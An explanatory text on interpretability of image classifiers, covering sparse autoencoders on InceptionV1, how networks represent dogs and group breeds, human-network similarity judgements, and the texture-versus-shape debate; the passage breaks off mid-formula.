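If a layer stores features in superposition, one has to find their directions without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by rewriting the layer's activations x as a sum of a few items from a larger dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give a standard version:

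z = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x′ = Σ z_i d_i.

Each d_i is a direction in the dictionary, z_i is the amount of it in the current activations, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |z_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total amount used. Olshausen and Field applied nearly the same objective to patches of photographs in 1996, using pixels rather than activations.

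In the two-unit example, an ear produces the activations (0.87, 0.5). A dictionary whose items each match a single unit represents the ear with amounts of 0.87 and 0.5, which total 1.37. A dictionary with an item in the ear's own direction needs only an amount of 1. The penalty is therefore lower when the dictionary includes the ear's direction, even though nothing is labelled as an ear.

The same penalty can also hide a feature. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always appear together at strength 1. The penalty is 2 with a separate item for each feature but only √2, about 1.41, with a single item for the pair, so the autoencoder will tend to learn the single item. Dogs' ears nearly always appear with dogs' heads, so an autoencoder might learn one item for a head with ears even if the network could tell the two apart.

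### Missing curves and divided units

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. Their dictionaries had two to eight times as many items as the layers had units. Each autoencoder learned from 5 billion activations. Gorton sampled strong activations more often because most positions in a photograph produce little activity.

For curves, Gorton built a dictionary from the mixed3b units with 5 by 5 filters, which include most of the known curve units. The dictionary had eight items for every unit. Gorton measured how the items responded to drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as in the original study of the curve units. Some items closely matched known units, while others filled gaps between them, so the survey of single units had missed curve detectors even in the family that researchers had studied most closely.

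The autoencoders also divided some polysemantic units. Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it into three main features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the last was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of the penalty λ. As λ rose, the feature for both orientations weakened and the separate ones grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

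Another unit, number 44 in conv2d1, was not in the original catalogue. Its items responded to brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. Unit 376 in mixed3b, which responds most to boundaries with fur on one side, contributed to one item for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Gorton presents these as examples from a very early study, so we can't use them to estimate what share of polysemantic units an autoencoder can separate.

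### Animal parts in the middle layers

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this work to layers mixed4a through mixed4e and examined the separate branches formed by InceptionV1's side-by-side filters. Its dictionaries had 16 items per unit. The autoencoder kept the 32 largest activations at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

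In mixed4d, items for animal parts had about 40% to 60% of their weight in the branch with 5 by 5 filters, which Bozoukov takes as evidence that the branch specialises in such parts. But the percentage appears to be the length of an item's vector within the branch divided by its full length. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 units, so a vector spread evenly over all 528 would already score √(64/528) = 35%. The specialisation may therefore be moderate, and much of each part's representation lies in other branches.

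Bozoukov also traced one set of connections across layers. Items for animals facing left and right in mixed4b led to an item for animal faces in mixed4c, which led to items for dogs' legs and fluffy white dogs in mixed4d. Some of these match named parts better than the small number of part units in other networks would suggest. But Bozoukov chose examples and didn't measure how well the items detect labelled legs or faces.

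### Measuring superposition

Bereska and colleagues propose a way to measure how many features a layer effectively holds. They calculate each dictionary item's share p_i of the total activation over many images, then compute

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), ψ = F / N,

where N is the number of units. If three items are equally active in a layer of two units, F is 3 and ψ is 1.5. If one item accounts for 80% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is 1.9 and ψ is 0.95. The measure then indicates no superposition, although three features still share two units. It is a measure of how evenly the layer uses its dictionary more than a count of features.

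In toy networks where the researchers could calculate superposition directly, the autoencoder estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values. In ordinary networks, the estimate depends on dictionary size and on λ, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only layers analysed with the same settings.

They used the measure to test whether superposition is linked to adversarial examples, which are images that a network mislabels after changes people hardly notice. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that interference between features might make such errors possible. If so, training a network to resist these images should reduce superposition.

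It did so only in some cases. Small networks with two classes developed up to twice as many effective features, while those with ten classes lost up to 60% of theirs. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and the deepest layers ended up with as many as four times their original number. These results contradict the prediction that resistance always comes with less superposition. Interference might still contribute to errors in particular networks, since the experiment didn't change superposition separately from the rest of the training.

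### Decomposing effects instead of activations

An autoencoder trained on activations can find features that have no influence on the class scores. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore decompose each unit's effect on the output. In the simplest version, the contribution of unit j to a class score y is

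c_j = h_j × ∂y/∂h_j,

where h_j is the unit's activation and the gradient is the rate at which the score would change with it. A unit with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −3 contributes −6, so it can be strongly active and still count against the class. For their main results, Melander and colleagues averaged the gradients over ten steps from a baseline, which makes the contributions add up to the score.

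Researchers calculated each unit's contribution to the highest class score for 50,000 photographs in ResNet-50, then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions, with three features for every unit. The features reproduced an average of 85% of the variation in the contributions across layers. They matched individual ImageNet classes more closely than single units did, and more closely than features learned from activations, especially in the middle layers.

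Part of that advantage comes from the method itself. The contributions for a panda photograph normally measure effects on the panda score, so they contain class information that the activations lack. This objection applies less to the ablation results. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of units with the largest weights in the two most relevant items greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. Across classes, items based on contributions also identified the necessary units more reliably than items based on activations.

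Some items correspond to properties that several classes share. Two items associated with violins highlighted shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. A part that helps identify many classes could therefore appear as one group of units, even if no unit in the group responds only to that part.

### Does the network represent an ear?

A network can represent an ear even if no single unit stands for one. In the two-unit example, neither unit responds only to ears, but when an ear appears alone, a weighted sum of their outputs recovers it exactly. The next layer of a convolutional network computes such sums at every position, so it could use the ear without an ear unit.

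This doesn't establish that real classifiers have an ear feature. Fong and Vedaldi's weights for "ear" in AlexNet's layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with those for "dog", so about half of the squared length of the ear direction (0.72² = 0.52) lies along the dog direction. The weighted combination may detect ears partly by detecting dogs. The other half could carry information about ears specifically, or about heads, fur or the upper edge of an animal. In the earlier AlexNet study, even the best combination of units detected cats' ears poorly.

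A convincing test would use some images of dogs with the ears cropped out and others of ears without most of the head. Activation along the direction should be low for the first kind and high for the second. The direction should also detect ears better than the same kind of combination of units trained on an earlier layer or on an untrained network, since a flexible enough method can detect ears from the pixels alone.

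One would then remove the direction to see whether the classifier uses it. If d is a direction of length 1, subtracting (x · d)d from the activations x sets the reading for d to zero. But in the two-unit example, removing the ear's direction also lowers the reading for a wheel from 1 to 0.75, because the two directions overlap. A drop in accuracy on dogs could come from damage to other features, so one would also need to measure those.

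A failed search for an ear feature would also be hard to interpret. The dictionary might be too small, or it might have separate features for floppy, pointed and left-facing ears. The feature might also not be a direction at all. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up activations without changing their direction can switch later units on or off, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. A single weighted sum doesn't capture this.

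## How does a network represent dogs, and is its category ours?

About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of dog, depending on whether one counts wild dogs such as the dingo. No class is simply "dog", because ImageNet takes its class names from the most specific level of WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The labels used to train a classifier therefore don't indicate that Samoyeds and Chihuahuas are both called dogs.

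### What breed labels reward

Separating dogs from everything else still reduces the network's error in training. If the network gives all 1,000 classes the same probability, its error on a photograph is log 1,000 = 6.91. If it can detect a dog but not the breed, it can divide the probability equally among the 120 dog classes, and the error on a photograph of a dog falls to log 120 = 4.79. Detecting the dog therefore reduces the error by 2.12, and identifying the breed can reduce it by up to 4.79 more.

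A unit that responds to all dogs is enough for the first saving. Suppose all the class scores are equal and this unit adds 4 to each of the 120 dog scores. Softmax turns that into a factor of e⁴ ≈ 54.6, so the total probability of the dog classes rises from 12% to

(120 × 54.6) / (120 × 54.6 + 880) = 88%.

The breeds remain equally likely. To tell them apart, the network also needs units that respond to some dogs more than others, such as units that detect curly fur or pointed ears.

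The label also stays the same whichever way a dog faces. Photographs show dogs facing left and right, and training programs commonly mirror photographs at random, so the network has to give the same label to two different arrangements of pixels.

### From fur to heads

InceptionV1 starts detecting dogs from the texture of their fur. Some units in mixed3a are fur precursors, and units in mixed3b combine them into detectors for fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. Their weights favour patches of fur that converge in a particular way, so fur that all runs in one direction should activate them less. The researchers who catalogued these units think the units are probably quite specific to ImageNet, which contains many dogs.

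The same layer has eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads. Later layers detect larger heads by combining eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit in this process that spans four layers and processes left-facing and right-facing heads separately. Over three of the layers, each unit on the left-facing path has a counterpart on the right-facing path. The weights between the two paths are negative at each step, so evidence for one direction lowers the activation for the other. Units at the end of the circuit have positive weights from both paths and respond to a head facing either way.

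A simplified version shows what the negative weights do. Let l and r be the activations for left-facing and right-facing heads in one layer. The next layer computes

l′ = ReLU(l − 0.5r) and r′ = ReLU(r − 0.5l),

the layer after that repeats the step, and a final unit adds the two results.

| Evidence for left, right | After one step | After two steps | Final unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
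| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the evidence for left starts slightly stronger than the evidence for right, and the difference grows until no evidence for right remains. In the last row, strong evidence for both directions produces a weaker final response than evidence for one alone. Without the negative weights, the final unit would output 2. Olah and colleagues therefore compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

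The positions of the weights matter too. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. The final units detect left-facing heads in an area that extends right from the centre, and right-facing heads in an area that extends left. This puts the snout at the same point in both cases, because the rest of a left-facing head lies to the right of its snout.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent found this solution, since the network could have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They also note that some connections bypass the two paths, so the circuit is only part of how the network detects heads. When Olah's team removed the unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network made errors on right-facing animals. This shows that the classifier uses the separate paths, but not whether the suppression between them matters.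 One could test that by setting only the negative weights to zero and checking whether the network makes more mistakes.

### Is it a detector for dogs' heads?

The optimised image for unit 409 in mixed4b looks like a head, with a snout, eyes and fur, and Olah concludes that the unit detects something more like a dog's head than a snout or a type of fur. But people use the word "head" for a part of an animal's body. A dog's head is still a head when seen from behind, and a fur hat with three dark buttons isn't one.

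Such cases can distinguish a detector for the part from a detector for its usual appearance.

| Test image | Detector for the part people name | Detector for an arrangement of snout, eyes and fur | Detector for the same pieces in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog's face | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| The same face with its pieces rearranged | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| A fur hat with three buttons placed like eyes and a nose | Weak | Strong | Strong |
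| The back of a dog's head | Strong | Weak | Weak |

The circuit for left-facing and right-facing heads is evidence against the account in the last column, at least for the units in that circuit, because their weights depend on where the pieces are. The hat and the back of the head would distinguish between the accounts in the other two columns, but optimised images and the most activating photographs provide little evidence about either case. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles, which would test the response to the back of the head.

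The second column seems most likely to describe a single unit in a middle layer. In most photographs of dogs, the differences between the columns matter little because a visible face normally includes a snout, eyes and fur. The network could also recognise the back of a head through other units, such as those for ears or necks, so a weak response from one unit wouldn't prove that the network lacks the category.

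The word "dog" may be too narrow as well. Removing the head-and-neck unit affected animals in general, and Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found units in the same network that respond to both mammals and wheeled vehicles. They scored how well a unit N picks out a group of classes G by

R = Q₁(responses to images in G) / Q₃(responses to all other images),

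where Q₁ is the value that a quarter of the responses fall below and Q₃ the value that three quarters fall below. If R is above 1, at least three quarters of the images in the group activate the unit more than at least three quarters of the other images do. For wheeled vehicles, no unit in the first block with side-by-side filters (mixed3a) picked out the group specifically, while some units in the sixth (mixed4d) did.

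Alsallakh and colleagues think the units that respond to vehicles and mammals detect a pose that both can have. Olah and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation for units that respond to cars as well as cats or dogs. Each explanation could be right for different units. Researchers can't tell which applies from the average responses to each class, which Alsallakh and colleagues used, but they could by testing the units with cars and dogs in different poses.

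### The level at which people say "dog"

Most people who see a photograph of a terrier call it a dog, rather than a terrier or an animal. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch named this middle level the basic level. Members of a basic category share many properties, including their overall shape, and differ clearly from members of neighbouring categories. Animals have much less in common than dogs do, and learning that a dog is a terrier adds only a little information. The preferred level also depends on experience, so a dog breeder is more likely than most people to name the breed.

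ImageNet's labels are often more specific than "dog". *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior* describes an experiment in which people and a network named what they detected in the same images. The researchers compared the answers using a table of word meanings, but some of the network's labels were too specific to appear in it. They replaced those labels with terms one level up in WordNet, for example "otterhound" with "hound".

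A program can get the answer "dog" from a classifier by adding up the probabilities of the dog classes. If the network gives 30% to Samoyed, 25% to Great Pyrenees and 20% to Eskimo dog, the total for "dog" is at least 75%, even though no single breed gets more than 30%. But people have to give the program the list of dog breeds, so the sum doesn't show that the network itself groups them together.

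### Do the breeds group together?

A network's mistakes offer some evidence that it groups classes. Alsallakh and colleagues counted how often trained networks confused each pair of ImageNet classes, then reordered the classes to put those often confused next to each other. The classes formed two large blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts. In more than 98% of the mistakes, the right class and the predicted class were in the same block. If the blocks were equal in size and the mistakes random, that would be true of about half.

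Each block contained smaller blocks. Reordering the classes can make a pattern look tidier than it is, but Alsallakh and colleagues found the same grouping when they ordered the classes by WordNet, which the networks had never used. AlexNet separated dogs from other classes but often confused certain breeds with each other. InceptionV1, which has more layers, was more accurate on similar classes like these.

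After AlexNet had gone through the training images once, the broad groups were already visible, and smaller groups emerged during the second pass. To see which layers separate the groups, Alsallakh and colleagues trained a probe on each layer. The early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the network's output did, but finer distinctions needed deeper layers. Outdoor colours, fur and straight edges may be enough to guess an image's broad group, so the early layers don't necessarily need units for "animal" or "artefact".

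Confusing two breeds also doesn't require a category of dogs. If w_a and w_b are the final layer's weights for two breeds and x is the activations below, the difference between their scores is

(w_a − w_b) · x,

apart from a constant. It is small whenever the network has little information that separates the two. Many breeds look alike, so a program that compared only fur and outlines would probably confuse them too. The same objection applies to Mahaut and Baroni's finding that, in the late layers of most networks they tested, the images closest to a photograph of a sporting dog were all dogs. It would be more telling if a Chihuahua's activations were closer to a Great Dane's than to those of a small cat in the same pose and setting.

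Alsallakh and colleagues also tested whether AlexNet would benefit from training on the groups as well as the individual classes. They added branches to its convolutional layers to predict broad groups of classes, starting with three in the first layer, and removed the branches after training.

| Network | Correct class not ranked first | Correct class not in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 42.6% | 19.6% |
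| AlexNet trained with groups | 34.3% | 13.0% |

Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to information about the hierarchy. But the branches also send corrections directly to the early layers, which can make training easier however the classes are grouped. The researchers mention this benefit too. A comparison with branches that predict random groups of classes would show how much of the improvement comes from the hierarchy.

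### Choosing the odd one out

Asking which objects are alike tests more than whether a network can tell them apart. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave people and a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet the same task, which was to choose the odd one out of three images. They used 4.7 million existing human choices about images of 1,854 objects. For the network, they used 24,102 images of the same objects and generated 20 million choices from the activations z in the last layer before the class scores. The similarity of two images was

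S_ij = z_i · z_j,

and the image outside the most similar pair was the odd one out.

A network can represent animals and still choose differently from a person. Suppose it has two activations, the first standing for "white and fluffy" and the second for "animal".

| Pair | Similarity | Similarity with the animal activation doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Samoyed (3, 2) and white rug (3, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Samoyed (3, 2) and black Labrador (0.5, 2) | 5.5 | 17.5 |
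| Black Labrador (0.5, 2) and white rug (3, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Labrador is the odd one out at first, even though the network has the information needed to group the dogs. When the animal activation is doubled, the rug becomes the odd one out instead. The choice depends on both which properties the network represents and how much weight each one has.

To find the properties behind the choices, Mahner and colleagues described each object by a list of numbers y, none of them negative and most of them near zero. They adjusted the lists until they predicted the choices well, with the probability that i and j are the most similar pair given by

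exp(y_i · y_j) / [exp(y_i · y_j) + exp(y_i · y_k) + exp(y_j · y_k)].

Each position in the list is a dimension, such as "round" or "related to food". The human choices gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classified each one as visual (how an object looks), semantic (what it is), mixed or unclear. They agreed in 82% of cases, and a third rater decided the rest.

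People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network had a larger proportion of visual and mixed ones. The difference was greater in VGG-16's earlier layers, and it also appeared in four other networks, though one of them, the image-and-text model CLIP, had a smaller visual bias. The result doesn't rest only on the raters' opinions, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they used a program to predict each dimension from the meanings of the objects' names.

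The overall correlation between the human and network similarities was 0.55. The best-matching pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but even these pairs could cover different things. The animal dimension in humans was consistently high for animals, while the closest network dimension was very low for some animals and high for some cages, mesh and natural objects. Cages often appear around animals, so the network may again be responding to what tends to accompany an object.

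Standard interpretation methods hadn't revealed this problem. Mahner and colleagues had generated images to maximise the network's dimensions, and these images matched the labels people had given the dimensions. The mismatch became obvious only when they looked for images that scored high for the network and low for people, or the reverse.

People and the network also sometimes made the same choice for different reasons, which counting matching answers would not reveal. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured the effect on each choice, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16.

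The result may not apply to how people recognise objects at a glance. People choosing the odd one out have time to use what they know about dogs and rugs, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that rapid recognition may rely on a visual strategy like the network's. The wording of the task seems to matter less. In the preprint, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) asked one group to attend to the object and another to the whole image. The two groups' choices agreed about as well as choices within the object group did.

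Other comparisons suggest that the differences between networks and people depend on the task. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that every convolutional network it tested matched human behaviour best in its final layer, as VGG-16 did here, while some transformers did so in earlier layers. *MAME*, which uses people's feedback to explore which image changes are noticeable, found that people and networks agreed well on high-level features but less well on low-level ones. A network can be sensitive to the same high-level changes as people but weight them differently when grouping objects.

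*Universal dimensions of visual representation* compared more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with different designs and training tasks. Some recurred across the networks, including semantic properties as well as simple image statistics. Different networks therefore learn some of the same semantic dimensions, even if these have less influence on the similarities between a network's representations than on people's similarity judgments.

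### Dogs, fish and cars

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used the same kind of task to compare different levels of category. Their new dataset of human choices, Levels, uses three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain broadly different things, fine triplets contain things from the same category, and boundary triplets test whether the chooser notices where one category ends and another begins. According to the preprint, 473 people took part.

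The correct answer was the one most people chose. The table shows how often individual people and the models chose it. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Triplets | People | Models before alignment | Models after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 70.4% to 93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

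A model can score higher than people because individuals often disagree with the majority. ViT-B, a transformer trained to classify labelled images, had the lowest coarse score and did little better than guessing when the objects were broadly different, although classifiers of this kind were close to the human level on boundary triplets. Its activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background.

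This is compatible with the finding that networks rarely confuse natural objects with artefacts, because the two results measure different things. A perfect classifier could represent dogs, fish and cars as three perpendicular directions. It would never confuse them, but the similarity between any two would be zero, so its choice between grouping the dog with the fish or with the car would be random. Training on class labels rewards keeping the classes apart, but it doesn't directly reward any particular arrangement of the distances between them.

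Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that networks capture similarities among closely related things, such as dog breeds, much better than broader relations. The boundary scores fit this view. The fine scores fit it less well, because most models reached only 46% to 58%, well below the human level. Evidently, a network that separates breeds correctly won't necessarily agree with people about which two breeds are most alike.

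Training on more everyday classes may not solve the problem either. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested models trained on Ecoset, an image collection whose classes are mostly basic-level categories, and these models matched human judgements very poorly. Ecoset differs from ImageNet in other ways too, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of replacing 120 breed labels with "dog". Most of the main models were transformers, and convolutional networks could score differently.

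To bring the models closer to people, the researchers first fitted a large image-and-text model to human choices. They used it to sort ImageNet photographs into broad clusters and to judge millions of new triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, it gave a probability p to each of the three possible pairs. They then adjusted the other models so that their own probabilities q came closer to these, by reducing

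Σ p log(p / q).

If p is 0.8 for the two dogs and 0.1 for each of the other two pairs, a model that assigns 1/3 to each pair has an error of 0.46. The error is zero when the model's probabilities match p. A second term kept the models' weights close to their original values to preserve the finer distinctions the models had already learned.

In ViT-B, images from the same basic category moved closer together, those from the same broader category moved somewhat closer, and those from different broad categories moved apart. Images of lizards moved closer to those of other animals. The models' uncertainty on coarse triplets also matched people's hesitation more closely, as its correlation with human response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

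With the broader grouping, accuracy on specific classes rose in 32 of 40 tests that gave a model one labelled example of each class. One of the largest gains was on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its previous level.

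## Do classifiers go by texture, local shape or overall form?

InceptionV1 has units for fur, snouts and whole dog heads, but their presence doesn't show which of them the label "Samoyed" depends on. Earlier researchers found that middle layers can encode an object's shape even when the shape doesn't determine the label, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*.

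Jiang and colleagues also distinguish a network's preference, which is the cue it follows when two cues disagree, from its reliance on a cue, which is the accuracy it loses without that cue. Suppose a network adds 3 points to a class's score for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape, and the best wrong class gets 1 point from chance resemblances. When texture and shape indicate different classes, the network picks the texture's class, 3 points to 2. When texture is removed, the right class still wins on shape, 2 points to 1, so the network prefers texture but doesn't rely on it.

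| Image | Score for "dog" | Best other score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 5 | 1 | Dog |
| Dog's shape with an elephant's skin | 2 | 3 (elephant) | Elephant |
| Dog without its texture | 2 | 1 | Dog |

This network always prefers texture, yet removing the texture costs it no accuracy.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The claim that convolutional networks go by texture comes mainly from a test of preference. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make 1,280 images that combined the contours of one picture with the surface patterns of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks sorted these images into 16 categories. All four networks had labelled the source pictures correctly.

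The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Followed the shape | Followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Many answers matched neither, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial share of the images seemed hard for people and networks alike.

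The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and fell even further behind on pictures reduced to their edges. A first layer full of edge filters evidently doesn't make a network good at recognising objects from edges alone. But silhouettes and edge pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, which could by itself explain the errors, so Geirhos and colleagues turned to images with conflicting cues, which look more like photographs.

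They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images followed the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The preference for texture therefore comes largely from the training images rather than the architecture.

The network retrained on repainted images had the right class among its five highest-scoring classes for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, although it had never trained on any. The standard ResNet-50 had the right class in its top five for only 16.4% of the repainted images. A network trained on both sets, and then briefly on ordinary photographs alone, ranked the right class first for 76.7% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% after standard training.

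### Labels from small patches

Networks may follow texture because local patterns are enough to predict most ImageNet labels. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how far such patterns go in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They altered ResNet-50 so that no unit's receptive field was wider than a small patch. Their network, BagNet, scores each patch separately for every class and averages the results:

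s_c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · φ(p).

Here p is one of N overlapping patches, φ(p) is a list of 2,048 activations for that patch, and w_c is the list of weights for class c. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so the network has no information about their arrangement.

| Patch width, in pixels | Share of a 224-pixel-wide photograph | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
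| 17 | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| 33 | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| No limit (ordinary ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9% |

The first and last accuracies come from Geirhos and colleagues, who measured slightly lower values than Brendel and Bethge for the other two. Patches of 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet's accuracy.

BagNets are much worse at recognising repainted images than the originals. A BagNet that used patches 9 pixels wide was only 10.0% accurate when trained and tested on repainted images. Repainting evidently removes most of the local evidence that these networks rely on.

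Local evidence can also be a part that people name, rather than a texture. BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks, and the eyes and legs of animals were often important. The patches that counted most towards "tench", a large fish, often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the photograph.

BagNets show that a network can label most of ImageNet without using overall form, but ordinary networks might still use it, so Brendel and Bethge tested whether they behave like BagNets. If covering a dog's eye lowers a BagNet's score for the class by 2 points and covering a distant paw lowers it by 3, covering both lowers it by 5. A network that used the arrangement of the eye and paw could lose more or less than 5. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for regions more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks relied more on combinations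 of distant regions.

In another test, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images scrambled into a texture. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. The scrambling program matches statistics of a network's hidden activations, so it may have kept what VGG-16 uses and discarded what people use. It doesn't work with ResNets, and nobody fully understands why.

### Removing one cue at a time

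In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the claim that these networks favour texture. They object that forcing a network to choose between two cues shows which cue is more conspicuous, not which one the network needs, and that this test ignores colour.

They also criticise how Geirhos and colleagues made and used the images. The texture sources contained colours and local shapes. The "texture" of a bottle, for example, could be a picture of many bottles. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture's class covered more of the image than the shape's class. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each kind of object, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

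Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and weakened one cue at a time.

| Cue | How they weakened it |
|---|---|
| Overall shape | Cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces |
| Local shape | Cut it into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces |
| Texture | Averaged nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths fine patterns but keeps strong edges |
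| Colour | Converted it to greyscale |

To check the methods, the researchers measured texture by fine variation in brightness, and shape by how well the edges of the altered image matched those of the original. Smoothing the images preserved 52% of the texture measure and 80% of the shape measure. Cutting them into 36 pieces and shuffling the pieces left the texture measure unchanged but reduced the shape measure to 18%.

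Each of twenty people saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, and picked a category name from an alphabetical list or answered "not clear". The table gives accuracy on each kind of altered image as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
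| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Weakening local shape reduced accuracy more than weakening any other cue they tested, for every network and for people. The basic ResNet-50 still classified photographs fairly well when they were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, but not when they were cut into 36. With nine pieces, each was large enough to hold a dog's head in many of the photographs.

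A modern training recipe, which includes more varied alterations of the training images and a longer schedule, raised ResNet-50's score from 27.6% to 61.8%. The recipe doesn't help every design equally, since EfficientNet remained very sensitive to the loss of local shape. The transformer ViT did about as well as the better-trained ResNet-50, so transformers don't necessarily depend less on local shape. The image-and-text model CLIP came closest to people.

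The figure of 27.6% probably overstates the reliance on local shape, because shuffling damages all kinds of local pattern and adds false edges. Each of the 36 pieces is about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch fits entirely inside one piece at only about 2% of positions. A BagNet with patches of that size ignores how they are arranged, yet a seam would cross nearly every patch it scored. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge such artefacts, and note that some networks may do better because their training included similar alterations, such as covering parts of the image.

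Smoothing left about half of the measured texture, so the test may understate how much classifiers depend on it. Even so, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. The network depended on texture more than people did, though it depended on local shape more than on texture.

The features a network relies on vary with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images, and compared the results with those for five collections of ordinary photographs. For the ordinary photographs, shuffling reduced performance the most. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, which helps to identify stained tissue and skin conditions. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are greyscale. The satellite networks relied on texture much more than the others did, and they also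 relied on colour. Fields and housing estates form repeating patterns when seen from above, so texture often distinguishes the classes.

### Replies from 2026

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much of the texture claim to keep. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 88 people identify the shapes and textures in the images that Geirhos and colleagues used. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

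When networks could answer with any ImageNet class instead of the 16 categories, their first choice matched the shape for an average of 4% of images and the texture for 21%. A preference calculated from so few matching answers can mislead, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same 80% preference for shape as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate images for shape and texture. For each image, they ranked the network's scores for all classes and found the position r of the correct one. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, so second place counts for 0.5 and hundredth place for 0.01. If S is the sensitivity to shape and T the sensitivity to texture, the preference for texture is

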